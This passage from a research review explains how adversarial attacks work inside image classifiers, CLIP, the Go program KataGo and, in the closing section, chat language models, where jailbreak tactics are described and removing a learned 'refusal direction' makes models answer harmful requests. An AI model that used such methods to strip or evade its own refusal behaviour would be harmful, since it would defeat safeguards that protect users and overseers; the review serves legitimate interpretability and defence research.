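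Kroiz, Singh and colleagues repeatedly ran into this problem while investigating why models misbehave. In *Why Did My Model Do That?* they call careful changes to the prompt or environment by far their most effective way to check a hypothesis, but add that it can be hard to tell what a change actually alters. In a companion piece, *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, they warn that conflicting instructions and accidental hints can produce behaviour that looks interesting but has little to do with the model's motives. Researchers who investigate such a scenario tend to end up finding the flaw in its design.

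Changing only one thing is difficult in text. In Go, one can move a single stone and leave the rest of the board unchanged, but replacing "ten minutes" with "next month" changes the urgency, the plausibility of the request and perhaps the kind of office the scenario suggests. One remedy is to make the same change in several wordings. If "next month", "no rush" and "whenever you have time" all reduce the leaks by a similar amount, their shared meaning is probably responsible. Another is to make an edit of similar size that should not matter, such as changing the day of the week, and check that the failure rate stays the same.

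A clean edit can still mislead if a failure has more than one cause. Return to the assistant that receives a message from a manager with a deadline, and compare two simple rules it might have learned:

| Message | Leaks if either is present | Leaks only if both are present |
|---|---|---|
| Manager and deadline | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline only | Yes | No |
| Manager only | Yes | No |
| Neither | No | No |

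An analyst who removes one thing at a time from the original message will test only the middle two rows. Under the "either" rule, neither edit has any effect, and the analyst may wrongly dismiss both causes. Under the "both" rule, each edit stops the leak, and an analyst who tries only one will think it is the whole explanation, as could have happened with "max" and "min". Testing all four versions distinguishes the rules, but the number of versions doubles with each suspected cause. Five causes need 32 versions, or 960 responses at 30 each. A quicker check is to add each suspected cause to a message that the model handles correctly and see whether it produces the failure by itself.

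Even a complete table of this kind does not show which mechanism inside the model produces the behaviour, and Karvonen and colleagues claim only to explain behaviour. In the randomNum example, Gemma might have a feature for "upper and lower limits" that the two names activate together, or it might recall what functions with these parameter names usually do, without any separate feature for limits.

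However, the experiment gives researchers a good starting point for activation patching. It provides two prompts that differ only in the names of two parameters, and one prompt usually produces the error while the other almost never does.

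## Image classifiers, from readable attacks to the parts that cause them

Researchers have traced at least one attack on an image classifier from a visible pattern to the components responsible. Most image attacks are never traced this way, because they show no pattern a person could describe. A standard classifier takes about 150,000 numbers as input, three for each pixel, and an attacker who follows the gradient can change all of them slightly. Together the changes produce a different answer, but they don't have to form a shape across neighbouring pixels. When magnified, they usually look like coloured static.

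### Attacks with recognisable shapes

Casper and colleagues made attacks easier to read by restricting the search. They used BigGAN, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture over several layers. Their search altered the activations at one of those layers, and the later layers turned the result into a patch covering a sixteenth of a photograph. The search looked for the alteration δ that minimises

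average of L(C(photo with patch from δ), target class) + penalty for fine texture,

where C is the classifier and L is the error of its answer relative to the target class. The average covers many photographs, positions and distortions such as blurring, so the patch can't rely on the details of one picture. The patch of coloured circles that made a classifier mistake a bee for a fly came from a search of this kind.

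BigGAN had learned to draw recognisable things, so its patches tend to look like something whether or not that resemblance fools the classifier. The patches must also do more than show the target class, because when the researchers pasted in ordinary photographs of that class instead, the classifier's average confidence in it was only 0.24%. The generated patches could therefore work through the shapes people see or through subtler patterns they miss.

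Casper and colleagues tested their interpretation of the patches by using it to make predictions about natural images. If coloured circles push the classifier from "bee" towards "fly", a real object with coloured circles should do the same. They pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee, and the classifier, a ResNet-50, went from 55% confident that the picture showed a bee to 97% confident that it showed a fly. The photograph contains none of the subtle patterns that a search might have added, so this result supports their interpretation. In another case, adding something blue to pictures of Indian elephants made the classifier label them African elephants.

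It is much harder to tell how often such predictions come true. Casper and colleagues looked through the patches themselves and chose which motifs to test. They presented four types of copy-and-paste attack and allowed themselves up to ten natural patches for all but one. If each natural patch had a one in ten chance of working, trying ten would give a 65% chance of at least one success. For each type, they showed the 6 images out of 50 in which confidence in the target class rose most, and gave average confidences for those 6 only. They describe their evaluation as a proof of concept. A fairer test would include objects chosen by someone who had not seen the attacks, and would report the result for all 50 images.

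They compared their method with one that generates pictures to raise a class's score directly, without starting from photographs of another class. The pictures for "fly" contained little that resembled a traffic light, and those for "African elephant" were no bluer than those for "Indian elephant". This suggests the attacks gave them ideas that the other method would have missed. A search that starts from photographs of bees can find features that make a bee look like a fly to the classifier, even if those features are not typical of flies.

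The experiment shows that the pasted traffic light has a causal effect, but it is less certain which part of the object matters, because a traffic light has a dark, upright casing as well as coloured circles. Pasting in the same traffic light with its lamps greyed out, or a few coloured balls, would test the circles more directly. The experiment also doesn't show which components inside the ResNet-50 respond to the circles.

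### What a neuron's label means under attack

An obvious next step would be to look for a neuron, a single unit in the network, that detects coloured circles. Researchers often label a neuron by finding the images that activate it most and naming what they have in common. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2017) tested whether such labels still hold when someone attacks the network.

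The researchers attacked three networks at once, AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. They took the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and altered each one ten times, aiming at the ten classes to which the networks gave the lowest probability. For each neuron, they then compared the 500 ordinary images that activated it most with the 5,000 altered images that activated it most.

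One neuron in VGG-16 seemed to detect birds' heads, since the ordinary images that activated it most all showed them. The altered images that activated it most showed all sorts of objects, most of which the attack had made the network classify as birds. Altered images that really did contain birds activated it less. More generally, the more specific a neuron's preference among ordinary images, the less the contents of its top altered images matched that preference, and the more the attack's target classes matched it.

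Dong and colleagues describe these neurons as responding to patches that help distinguish one class from another, and conclude that the neurons do not truly detect objects or parts of objects. Their result follows partly from how they made the images. If activity in the "bird head" neuron raises the score for birds, an attack that targets "bird" is likely to activate it. The neuron may also respond to a real but fragile sign of birds' heads that the attack reproduced, as one side of the features-or-bugs debate would expect. On either account, the label is accurate for ordinary photographs but not for attacked ones.

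This is a serious problem for anyone who uses labels to explain an attack, because attacked images are the ones they need to explain. If a neuron labelled "fly wings" becomes active when the traffic light appears beside the bee, the network may have mistaken part of the traffic light for wings. Alternatively, if the neuron is close to the output, it may be active simply because the network is about to answer "fly", in which case its activity doesn't explain the mistake. Researchers would need both varied images and interventions to tell these explanations apart, as they would for any mechanistic claim.

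Dong and colleagues also trained the networks on attacked images, with a penalty whenever an attack changed the activations of the last convolutional layer. The ordinary and attacked images that activated each neuron most then showed similar things. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.4 to 3.9 percentage points, counting an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's first five guesses. The neurons' labels became more reliable, but they described new networks, so an analyst can't use them to explain why the original ones failed.

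### Shapes that appear after averaging

Attacks that look like static may contain recognisable shapes hidden by noise. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) tried to remove this noise by averaging perturbations, the changes that an attack adds to an image. They used 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes to attack 270 networks. For each network, they made ten copies of each photograph with slight random noise, which produced 2,700 perturbations per photograph. They then averaged each photograph's perturbations into one.

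The averages often showed the outline of the object in the original photograph, such as a shark, with light and dark reversed. Adding this reversed outline to the photograph reduces the object's contrast. Twelve people looked at each average and chose the object's class from the list of 20 without seeing the photograph. For one attack method, they were right 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The 80.7% figure excludes the best and worst scorer in each group.

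The researchers used another network, VGG-16, to compare the averages with perturbations from a single network. It recognised the class from 38 to 56% of the averages, depending on the attack method, but from only about 5% of the single perturbations. People did not take the same test on the single perturbations.

The averaging can't produce a shape out of independent noise, which tends to cancel out, but it can make a faint shape dominate. Suppose a shape common to all the networks accounts for 1% of the energy in each perturbation (the sum of its squared pixel changes), and the other 99% is independent from one network to the next. Averaging over 270 networks leaves the shared part at 0.01 and reduces the rest to 0.99/270, or about 0.004, so the shape now accounts for 73% of the energy. People would easily recognise it in the average, although it was a very small part of every individual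 attack.

Menn and colleagues argue that averaging does not change the nature of the perturbations, because the averages still fool networks. Four test networks classified 81.8% of the photographs correctly without an attack, 63.3% with perturbations from a single network, and 13.2% with the averages. But before this test, the researchers set the change at every pixel to the same size and kept only its direction. The result therefore shows that the shared shapes make a powerful attack at full strength, but not whether they account for most of the effect of an ordinary attack, where they may be much weaker.

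Two other experiments support their account. The shapes still appeared without the random noise, though less clearly, so the noise did not produce them. The researchers also split the averages along the outline of the object. Changing only the object reduced the networks' accuracy to between 32 and 37%, while changing only the background left it between 61 and 69%, even though the background was larger. The networks evidently depend more on the object than on its surroundings.

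All 2,700 perturbations start from the same photograph, and a network's gradient might follow the edges in its input to some extent regardless of what the network has learned. Averaging perturbations from untrained networks of the same designs would show how much of the outline comes from this effect.

Even if the shapes are real, they are of limited use for investigating one model. Averaging keeps what many networks share and removes anything peculiar to one of them, which may be the weakness a red-teamer found. Averaging also works poorly when the attack aims for a very different class. Menn and colleagues note that networks have many ways to turn a car into a snake, and that these tend to cancel out, so they demonstrated targeted attacks on similar classes. For example, the averaged attack that turned a hen into a cock made its crest larger and redder.

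### Written words that mislead CLIP

Researchers have traced a much more visible attack to components of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. One part of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, another does the same for text, and training makes the lists similar when an image and a caption belong together. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a tiger" and picks the closest. Goh and colleagues showed in 2021 that writing the name of another class on an image can change the answer. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this typographic attack with the word "tiger" written over an unrelated picture.

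This pattern can be tested by showing the model the same picture without the word. Joseph and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's last layer and used this comparison to find features that were more active when a photograph had a word added. Including features with similar directions brought the total to 495 out of 49,152. Setting these to zero raised accuracy on one set of typographic attacks from 54% to 79%, but on two others only from 66% to 72% and from 63% to 67%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 0.7 points. These features evidently account for some of the effect, but the experiment doesn't show how the written word activates them.

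### The attention heads that carry the word

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for that route in five versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. Each uses a vision transformer with an extra position called the class token, which gathers information from the image patches and provides the final description of the image. They trained probes to identify both the object in the photograph and the wrong class name printed on it from the class token at every layer. Information about the object built up gradually. Information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network, until the probe could name the word more than 99% of the time. The increases came from the attention layers.

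They then measured which attention heads look at text. They printed words along the bottom of 10,000 photographs, so they knew exactly which patches contained them, and calculated for each head

attention from the class token to text patches / attention from the class token to all patches.

A few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored far above the rest, and the probe's accuracy began to rise sharply only after the layers that contained them. In the smallest model, the researchers also looked at ordinary photographs in which the highest-scoring head attended unusually strongly to the patches. Many contained watermarks or copyright notices. This is a useful check on the head's label because nobody had added that text for the experiment.

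The researchers went through the heads from highest score to lowest, removing each one's contribution to the class token. They kept a removal only if it improved accuracy on photographs with misleading words. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary photographs had fallen by one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row had failed to help. This selected 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model and between 24 and 29 in the others, at most about a tenth of each model's heads.

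To show that the heads cause the failure, Hufe and colleagues adjusted where they look. They set the class token's attention to itself to a chosen value α and scaled its attention to the patches so that

new attention to a patch = (1 − α) × old attention to that patch / old attention to all patches.

At α = 0, everything a head passes to the class token comes from the patches, and at α = 1, none of it does. Raising α weakened the attack, and lowering α strengthened it. An effect in both directions is more convincing than a single improvement, which might come from disrupting the network in some other way.

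Removing the selected heads raised accuracy on photographs with printed class names by 17 to 22 percentage points. The researchers had used the same kind of attack to choose the heads, so their other tests are better evidence. On three sets of photographs of objects with handwritten notes stuck to them, accuracy rose by 9 to 31 points. Accuracy on ordinary photographs mostly stayed within a point of its original value, and the largest loss was 1.7 points, on a test of telling aircraft apart.

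Removing these heads made CLIP much worse at reading, as expected if they carry information about written words. On a test of picking the right word from a short list, the smallest model's accuracy fell from about 56% to 25%. The attack and its remedy also worked on a version of CLIP for diagnosing skin lesions. On one set of images, misleading text cut its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing the heads raised it to 81.4%.

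Hufe and colleagues also tried a simpler defence, using a program to find the text in each image and blur it. In all five models, this gave higher accuracy on the printed attacks than removing heads did. Blurring doesn't explain anything about CLIP, but it gives a rough estimate of how much damage the text did. By that measure, removing the heads undid 67 to 92% of the damage, depending on the model. Other heads probably cause some of the remaining damage.

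### Finding the heads without labels

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) objected in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* that a head that attends to text may not pass on what the text says. To examine the output of each head in the last fifth of the layers, they learned a separate dictionary of features for every head, using a method related to the sparse autoencoder.

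Their main method needs no class labels or images with added text. For each feature, they collected the images that activated it most and used CLIP to measure their average similarity. The similarity is high for a feature that detects Siamese cats but low for one that detects text, because text can appear on objects as different as a book cover, a street sign and a bottle. They selected heads whose features scored well below the average for their layer, then set α to 1 in those heads, as Hufe and colleagues had done.

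This raised average accuracy across five models from 45.6% to 82.4% on a set of photographs with sticky notes, and by 15 to 18 points on three other sets. When Liu and colleagues ran the earlier method on the same sets, it reached 63.7% on the first but matched theirs on one of the others.

The headline improvement of up to 46.9% is in percentage points and comes from one model on the sticky-note set, which has fewer than 200 images. That model's accuracy rose from 39.4% to 86.2%, with a 95% interval of 39 to 54 points for the gain. The headline loss of up to 1% is the average drop in accuracy on ordinary photographs across the five models. The worst-affected model lost 3.3 points. A refinement that switches a head off only when its output is unusually large reduced that loss to 0.4 points but also weakened the protection.

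Liu and colleagues also ran a control that the earlier study lacked. For each model, they switched off 20 random sets of late heads, each the same size as the selected set. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on photographs to which an image-editing model had added text:

| Model | Selected heads | Average random set | Best random set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +18.6 | −5.1 | +11.8 |
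| ViT-L/14 | +14.6 | −0.8 | +11.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | +23.3 | +7.9 | +16.5 |
| ViT-g/14 | +18.5 | +4.8 | +16.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | +12.8 | −3.7 | +12.6 |

Some random sets helped a lot, perhaps because they happened to include heads that carry information about text. An analyst who tried one set and saw a gain of 12 points could easily have credited the wrong heads. The selected heads beat all 20 random sets in every model, but in the largest model they beat the best random set by only 0.2 points. The random sets also did more harm to ordinary classification, lowering accuracy by 4 to 12 points on average.

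The method ranks heads less precisely than these results might suggest. When the researchers switched off heads one at a time, the rank correlation between a head's score and its actual effect was 0.71 in the smallest model and 0.40 in ViT-H/14. The score can also fail if the images used to compute it contain only a few different words. CLIP then rates unrelated pictures as similar because they share a word, so the features for text no longer stand out. With a set of five words, the correlation in ViT-H/14 fell to zero. Measuring similarity with a model trained without any text solved the problem.

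Liu and colleagues also ranked the heads by a second score, based on how strongly text patches support a head's features, and compared real words with scrambled letters. The two rankings were almost the same in the smallest model and similar in ViT-H/14, so the "text" heads seem to respond to the shapes of letters, whether or not they form a word. Some features inside the heads are more specific and respond mostly to one word, which helps to explain how "tiger" can produce the answer "tiger". In the smallest model, even a blank border gave a fairly accurate ranking, so some of its "text" heads may respond to borders too.

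### Why this attack could be traced

A written word is a simple pattern with a known position, so researchers could measure each head's attention to it. That would be much harder for a property such as an urgent tone that runs through a whole prompt. They could also guess where the weakness came from, since CLIP learned from captions and many photographs contain writing related to their captions. But with the bee and the traffic light, people had to pick out the pattern from the results of a search, and it is still unclear which property of the traffic light matters.

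The comparisons were also easy to make. The same photograph without the word was a natural control, and scrambled letters and blank borders helped separate the effect of writing from that of other additions. Most importantly, the proposed mechanism implied several predictions that could have failed. If certain heads carry written words to the class token, redirecting their attention should weaken the attack, leave most object recognition intact and make CLIP worse at reading, and it did all three. Better accuracy under attack would have been much weaker evidence by itself, as the random sets show. Studies that link attention heads to jailbreaks of language models need similar predictions, but there it is harder to predict which abilities should suffer.

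The explanation may not extend to larger systems that contain an image encoder like CLIP's. Many of them pass the patches directly to a language model, so a written word can bypass the class token, as Hufe and colleagues point out. Liu and colleagues adapted their method to three families of such systems and switched off the selected heads completely. Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL improved modestly. Switching off the selected heads worked clearly better than switching off random heads from the same layers only on the hardest of three sets of attacks. On an 8-billion-parameter InternVL model, switching off the heads changed the number of correct answers by at most 3 out of 3,166. When the researchers trained the dictionaries for that model a second time, the method chose mostly different heads in the deepest layer it had selected from, which suggests that it had not found a stable set of text heads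 in the model.

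## KataGo, the Go program beaten by an exploit people could learn

In the board game Go, an attacker can only make legal moves, so a successful attack leaves a game record that people can study. KataGo was the strongest freely available Go program when researchers attacked it in 2022, and it played far better than any person. The researchers found an attack clear enough for a human player to copy and looked for its cause inside the network.

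In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. The game ends when both players pass in a row.

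KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its network has two main outputs. The policy output gives a probability for each possible move, and the value output estimates the chance of winning. A search uses both to look ahead, trying likely moves and evaluating the positions they lead to. Visits per move measure the amount of search, and with 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

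### Training an opponent for one program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversarial policy, a player whose only goal is to beat one particular opponent. Their adversary started from random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, since learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo. When looking ahead, it chose its own moves with its own network and predicted the replies by running KataGo's network, without access to KataGo's weights. Because a random player would lose every game, training began against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

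This is the same kind of loop that automated red-teamers use, but here the rules of Go determine whether an attack succeeded, so false successes can't mislead the search.

The adversary must be exploiting something specific to KataGo, because it is too weak at Go to win through general skill. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the adversary, and it ranked at about the level of a novice after more than 2,300 games on a public server. KataGo easily beats players at that level.

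### Two exploits in the same program

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It secured one corner and left some stones in the areas that KataGo controlled. People would normally agree to remove such hopeless stones before counting, but under the computer rules KataGo had trained with, the stones prevented KataGo from scoring the areas around them. KataGo passed anyway, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and it won the three games in which it did not pass. After its last move, KataGo's value output always put its chance of winning above 99.5%.

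Wang and colleagues tested whether passing caused KataGo's losses by preventing the program from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,600 games, which is good evidence that passing was the cause.

They then repeated the search against KataGo with this defence in place and found a very different exploit. The new adversary sacrificed a small group, which KataGo surrounded with a large group that formed a closed loop. The adversary then slowly surrounded the loop and captured it. In one game, KataGo could have saved its stones until move 189, with moves that someone who had played for a few months might have found. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, often just one move before.

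With KataGo searching 4,096 visits per move, this adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the defended version and 97.3% of 1,000 games against the undefended version. It also won 72% of 50 games against the undefended version at ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer. With only 50 games, the true win rate at that setting could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. In five positions from other lost games, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

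The undefended KataGo had both weaknesses, but the first search found only the early pass. Finding that exploit took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, while finding the second took about 14%. The first search found the weakness that was easiest to reach, and an analyst who had only those games would have had no reason to suspect the second weakness.

Even within the second search, the pattern changed during training. After about 220 million of its 545 million training steps, the adversary was beating KataGo without search by capturing large groups that had few liberties and usually didn't form loops. This attack almost never worked against KataGo with 4,096 visits. Loops dominated from about 270 million steps onwards, and the adversary learned to beat KataGo with substantial search only near the end.

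### Why a loop might matter

David Wu, KataGo's creator, edited positions to test whether the loop itself caused KataGo's misjudgement. In the forum discussion *Go has been un-solved*, he reports that the misjudgement consistently disappeared when he broke the loop, even if the small group inside stayed surrounded. It did not seem to matter whether the loop's liberties lay outside it or were shared with the inner group.

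Wu also suggested that KataGo might count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. Its network is convolutional, so each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points, and information about distant stones has to travel step by step. If four stones in a row have one liberty each, the total rises from 1 to 4 and stops there, which is correct. In a loop with six liberties, the total would reach 6 after one circuit and 12 after two, unless the network also recorded where the count began. KataGo would then greatly overestimate the group's safety. Wu estimated that large, vulnerable loops occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, which would put little training pressure on the network to learn a more complicated method. He was more than 70% confident that this account was broadly right.

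Overcounting liberties probably doesn't fully explain KataGo's mistake. Wu's paper on KataGo, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), lists inputs that directly indicate when a stone's group has one, two or three liberties. A loop one move from capture has very few, so it isn't easy to see how the network could overcount them and rate the loop safe. Overcounting eyes may be a better explanation. In the discussion of *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu says his tests suggest that KataGo makes this mistake too, and he recommends studying eyes first. Two eyes make a group safe whatever surrounds it, so a network that counted one eye twice could rate a group safe even when it was short of liberties.

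The weakness does not depend on convolution. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network, so attention can connect distant points directly. It played at about the level of top professionals with 32,768 visits. They then trained an adversary that won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits, again by capturing loops. The weakness could still depend on loops being rare in self-play, since the transformer also learned by playing itself.

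Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, seem to have found the opposite. In games started from 24 positions that already contained loops, the original adversary beat a convolutional network 70.4% of the time but a hybrid with some transformer layers only 23.9% of the time. The hybrid also judged the loops more accurately. However, they did not train a new adversary against it. The original adversary won only 2.5% of full games against Tseng and colleagues' transformer at 512 visits, but a new adversary trained against that transformer won much more often.

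### What people and other programs have in common with KataGo's opponent and victim

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, learned the loop exploit from the adversary's game records and used it without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games on the KGS Go server against its top-ranked bot, a version of KataGo that the researchers did not run. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a very large advantage. Other people later used the exploit against several Go programs.

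A person can't win this way by memorising a sequence of moves, because the opponent's replies differ from game to game. Pelrine had to apply a general description, "get it to form a loop, then surround the loop", to new positions. This worked, which is strong evidence that the description is at least partly right about KataGo's weakness.

The adversary did much worse against two other superhuman programs, which it had not trained on. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. But it was using KataGo's network to predict their moves, so it often planned for the wrong replies. Pelrine beat Leela Zero with the same exploit, even when the program used 100,000 visits per move.

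These results are easier to reconcile given that the attack works only if a loop forms and the program misjudges it. A program may avoid loops simply because it prefers other moves. When Wu gave loop positions directly to Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, all three misjudged them badly. An early version of KataGo lost less often to the adversary partway through its training, apparently because it made many unnecessary defensive moves that happened to save its groups. The attack's success rate was therefore a poor measure of whether a program shared the faulty judgement.

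Shared misjudgements are good evidence that these programs learned a similar heuristic from self-play, though, as with image classifiers, they may compute it differently.

### The difference at layer 26

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the misjudgement by comparing KataGo's activations on two positions that differed only in the colour of one stone. Changing the colour broke the loop, but changed the score by at most one point and left the best next moves the same. KataGo's evaluation still changed greatly.

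At layer 25, the activations for the two positions were fairly similar. At layer 26, they differed strongly in a few of the layer's 256 channels, each of which holds one number for every point on the board. Two channels, labelled M4 and K15, stood out because they differed across the whole board. When the researchers gave the original position to a later version of KataGo that had trained on loops, its activations differed from the earlier network's in the same channels and in a similar way.

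They found the same channels in a hand-built position and in one based on a real game. As a control, they changed a stone in a position where the loop was already broken. The two channels showed no unusual difference, so their response depends on more than a stone changing place.

The evidence about the channels is still correlational, because the researchers changed the board and compared differently trained networks but did not change M4 or K15 to see whether KataGo's judgement changed too. The channels might detect loops or only reflect a mistake made elsewhere. For example, a channel that held KataGo's estimate of who was winning could behave the same way. It would change when breaking the loop changed the estimate and when retraining corrected it, but would stay much the same in the control. M4 and K15 differed less in the pair based on a real game where the group was safe with or without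 the loop, which also fits this explanation.

The channels may also come too late in the network to be the original cause. The original and retrained networks began to differ markedly around layers 21 and 22, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that layer 26 may not be the root of the problem.

Activation patching could test whether channels M4 and K15 cause the mistake. If they do, copying their activations from the position with the broken loop into the run on the loop position should make KataGo's win estimate accurate. Copying them in the other direction should bring the mistake back, and copying random channels from the same layer should do neither. Even if the test gave these results, the channels might carry a general estimate of who is winning. To rule that out, researchers could patch them between positions that have no loops but differ in who is ahead, where channels specific to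 loops should have little effect.

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* describes a similar experiment on Leela Zero. It studied ladders, chases across the board whose outcome can depend on a single distant stone. The network gave the move that continued the ladder a typical probability of about 40% without such a stone and 3% with it. Copying one channel's activations in the first five layers from boards with the stone to boards without it accounted for 79.9% of the difference in log probability. The next most important channel accounted for 15.7%. This is much better evidence that an identifiable component drives a judgement, although the experiment covered only ladders running in one direction and did not show how the network computes the channel's values.

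The discussion of that work named KataGo's loop exploit as a promising next target. No published study appears to have run the equivalent test on M4 and K15, so their causal role is still unknown.

### How the exploit returned

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions that contained loops. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 5.9% of games against a retrained network without search, and none of 400 when the network used 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the retrained networks until it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. The updated adversary still captured loops, but formed them near the middle of one side instead of in a corner. Its win rate against the original KataGo fell from 97.3% to 55.8%.

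Tseng and colleagues tested networks with more of this training. They also ran nine rounds in which a victim learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new victim. New or further-trained adversaries beat all of them often, again by capturing loops:

| Victim | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
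| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| Victim after nine rounds | 59% | 42% |

With a little search, the victims in the nine-round experiment usually beat all the earlier adversaries, so they had learned something useful about the loops they had met. But they did not generalise well to loops with a different size, position or inner group. These differences look minor to people, who can defend against all such loops by capturing the inner group in time.

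An adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits with a new exploit that did not involve a loop. It got KataGo to give away two stones. KataGo then needed to recapture but could not, because the superko rule forbids repeating an earlier board position. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, Wu reports that switching the superko rule in these positions did not change the network's predictions, even though the rule decided the outcome. The exploit became less effective when KataGo searched more. It is also hard for people to learn, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, so people can't always easily use an exploit they can explain.

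This adversary started from an early version of the original adversary, from before it had settled on loops. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary from the same starting version against the victim from the nine-round experiment, and that one did learn to capture loops. So the starting point alone did not determine which weakness the search would find.

Wu's later explanation for why loops keep recurring is that KataGo may have many weaknesses involving them, rather than one faulty rule for all of them. Loops differ in size, in whether they enclose an eye, in how many liberties each group has, and in many other ways that affect the right move. Because loops are rare in self-play, the network may handle many of these combinations badly. An adversary needs only one or two such cases to win, so it has little reason to look for others.

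Retraining may have left one faulty way of counting in place and added exceptions for familiar loops. Or KataGo may never have had a general rule for loops, only many heuristics that fail in related situations. The attacks fit both possibilities. Researchers could distinguish them by repeating the patching test on several kinds of loop within one network. If the same channels caused KataGo to misjudge loops in a corner, on the side and with a very small inner group, that would be good evidence for a shared mechanism.

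## Jailbreaks of language models, one internal mechanism or many

A jailbreak is a change to a prompt that makes a language model answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Some jailbreaks give the model a character to play. Others hide the request in code or among harmless tasks. An attacker can also have a second language model reword the request until the attack works, or use a computer search to find a suffix, a string added to the end of the request that usually makes no sense to people.

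These attacks would fall into separate clusters if grouped by tactic, but they might all act on the same structure inside the model. If so, one repair could stop many of them. Attacks that look alike might also work in different ways, as may be true of the loops that beat KataGo.

### A single direction for refusal

The case for a shared mechanism begins with how models refuse. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed

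r = average activation on harmful instructions − average activation on harmless instructions.

They did this at every layer, for several positions between the instruction and the reply. They then kept the vector that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions.

To remove this direction, they replaced the activations x at every layer and position with x − (r̂ · x)r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. The models then answered many harmful requests that they had almost always refused. Adding r at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. For most of the models, removing the direction barely changed scores on tests of general knowledge and school maths, so the intervention had not simply damaged them.

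This is good evidence that the direction helps to cause refusal, but it may not be the only cause. With the direction removed, three Llama-2 models gave harmful answers to only 4 to 23% of a standard set of 159 harmful requests when using their usual system prompt, and to 61 to 80% without that prompt. Some of the remaining responses may have been weak answers rather than refusals, but something other than this direction probably still caused refusals. Arditi and colleagues also warn that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

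Later researchers found more directions. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that whole families of directions can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Each kind had its own direction, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much. Analysis with a sparse autoencoder suggested that this was because the refusals shared a core of features, while other features specific to each kind affected the style of the refusal.

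Arditi and colleagues also examined how one attack affects the refusal direction. They added an optimised suffix to 128 harmful requests and gave them to a small Qwen model. At the last position of the prompt, the direction became about as weak as it was for harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it strong. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction attended mainly to the optimised suffix and much less to the request. The random suffixes are a useful control, but the experiment covers one optimised suffix and one model.

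### Shifts that different attacks share

If refusal depends largely on one direction, many attacks might work by weakening it. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, looked for a common effect across 25 types of jailbreak, 352 harmful requests and four chat models. For each type that worked well on a model, they took a middle layer's activations for each request with the jailbreak and subtracted the activations for the request alone. The average difference is that type's jailbreak vector.

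The differences clustered by type. Even the optimised suffixes clustered together, although the search had made a different one for each request and they shared no readable meaning. The vectors for different types still pointed partly the same way, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Random directions in a space this large would have a similarity close to 0.

A similarity of 0.5 is compatible with both sides of the debate. Suppose each jailbreak vector is the sum of a part that all the attacks share, with length s, and a part peculiar to its type, with length u. If these parts are all at right angles to one another, the similarity between two vectors is

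s² / (s² + u²),

which equals 0.5 when s and u are equal. An analyst could then find a shared mechanism by studying the first part, or separate ones by studying the second.

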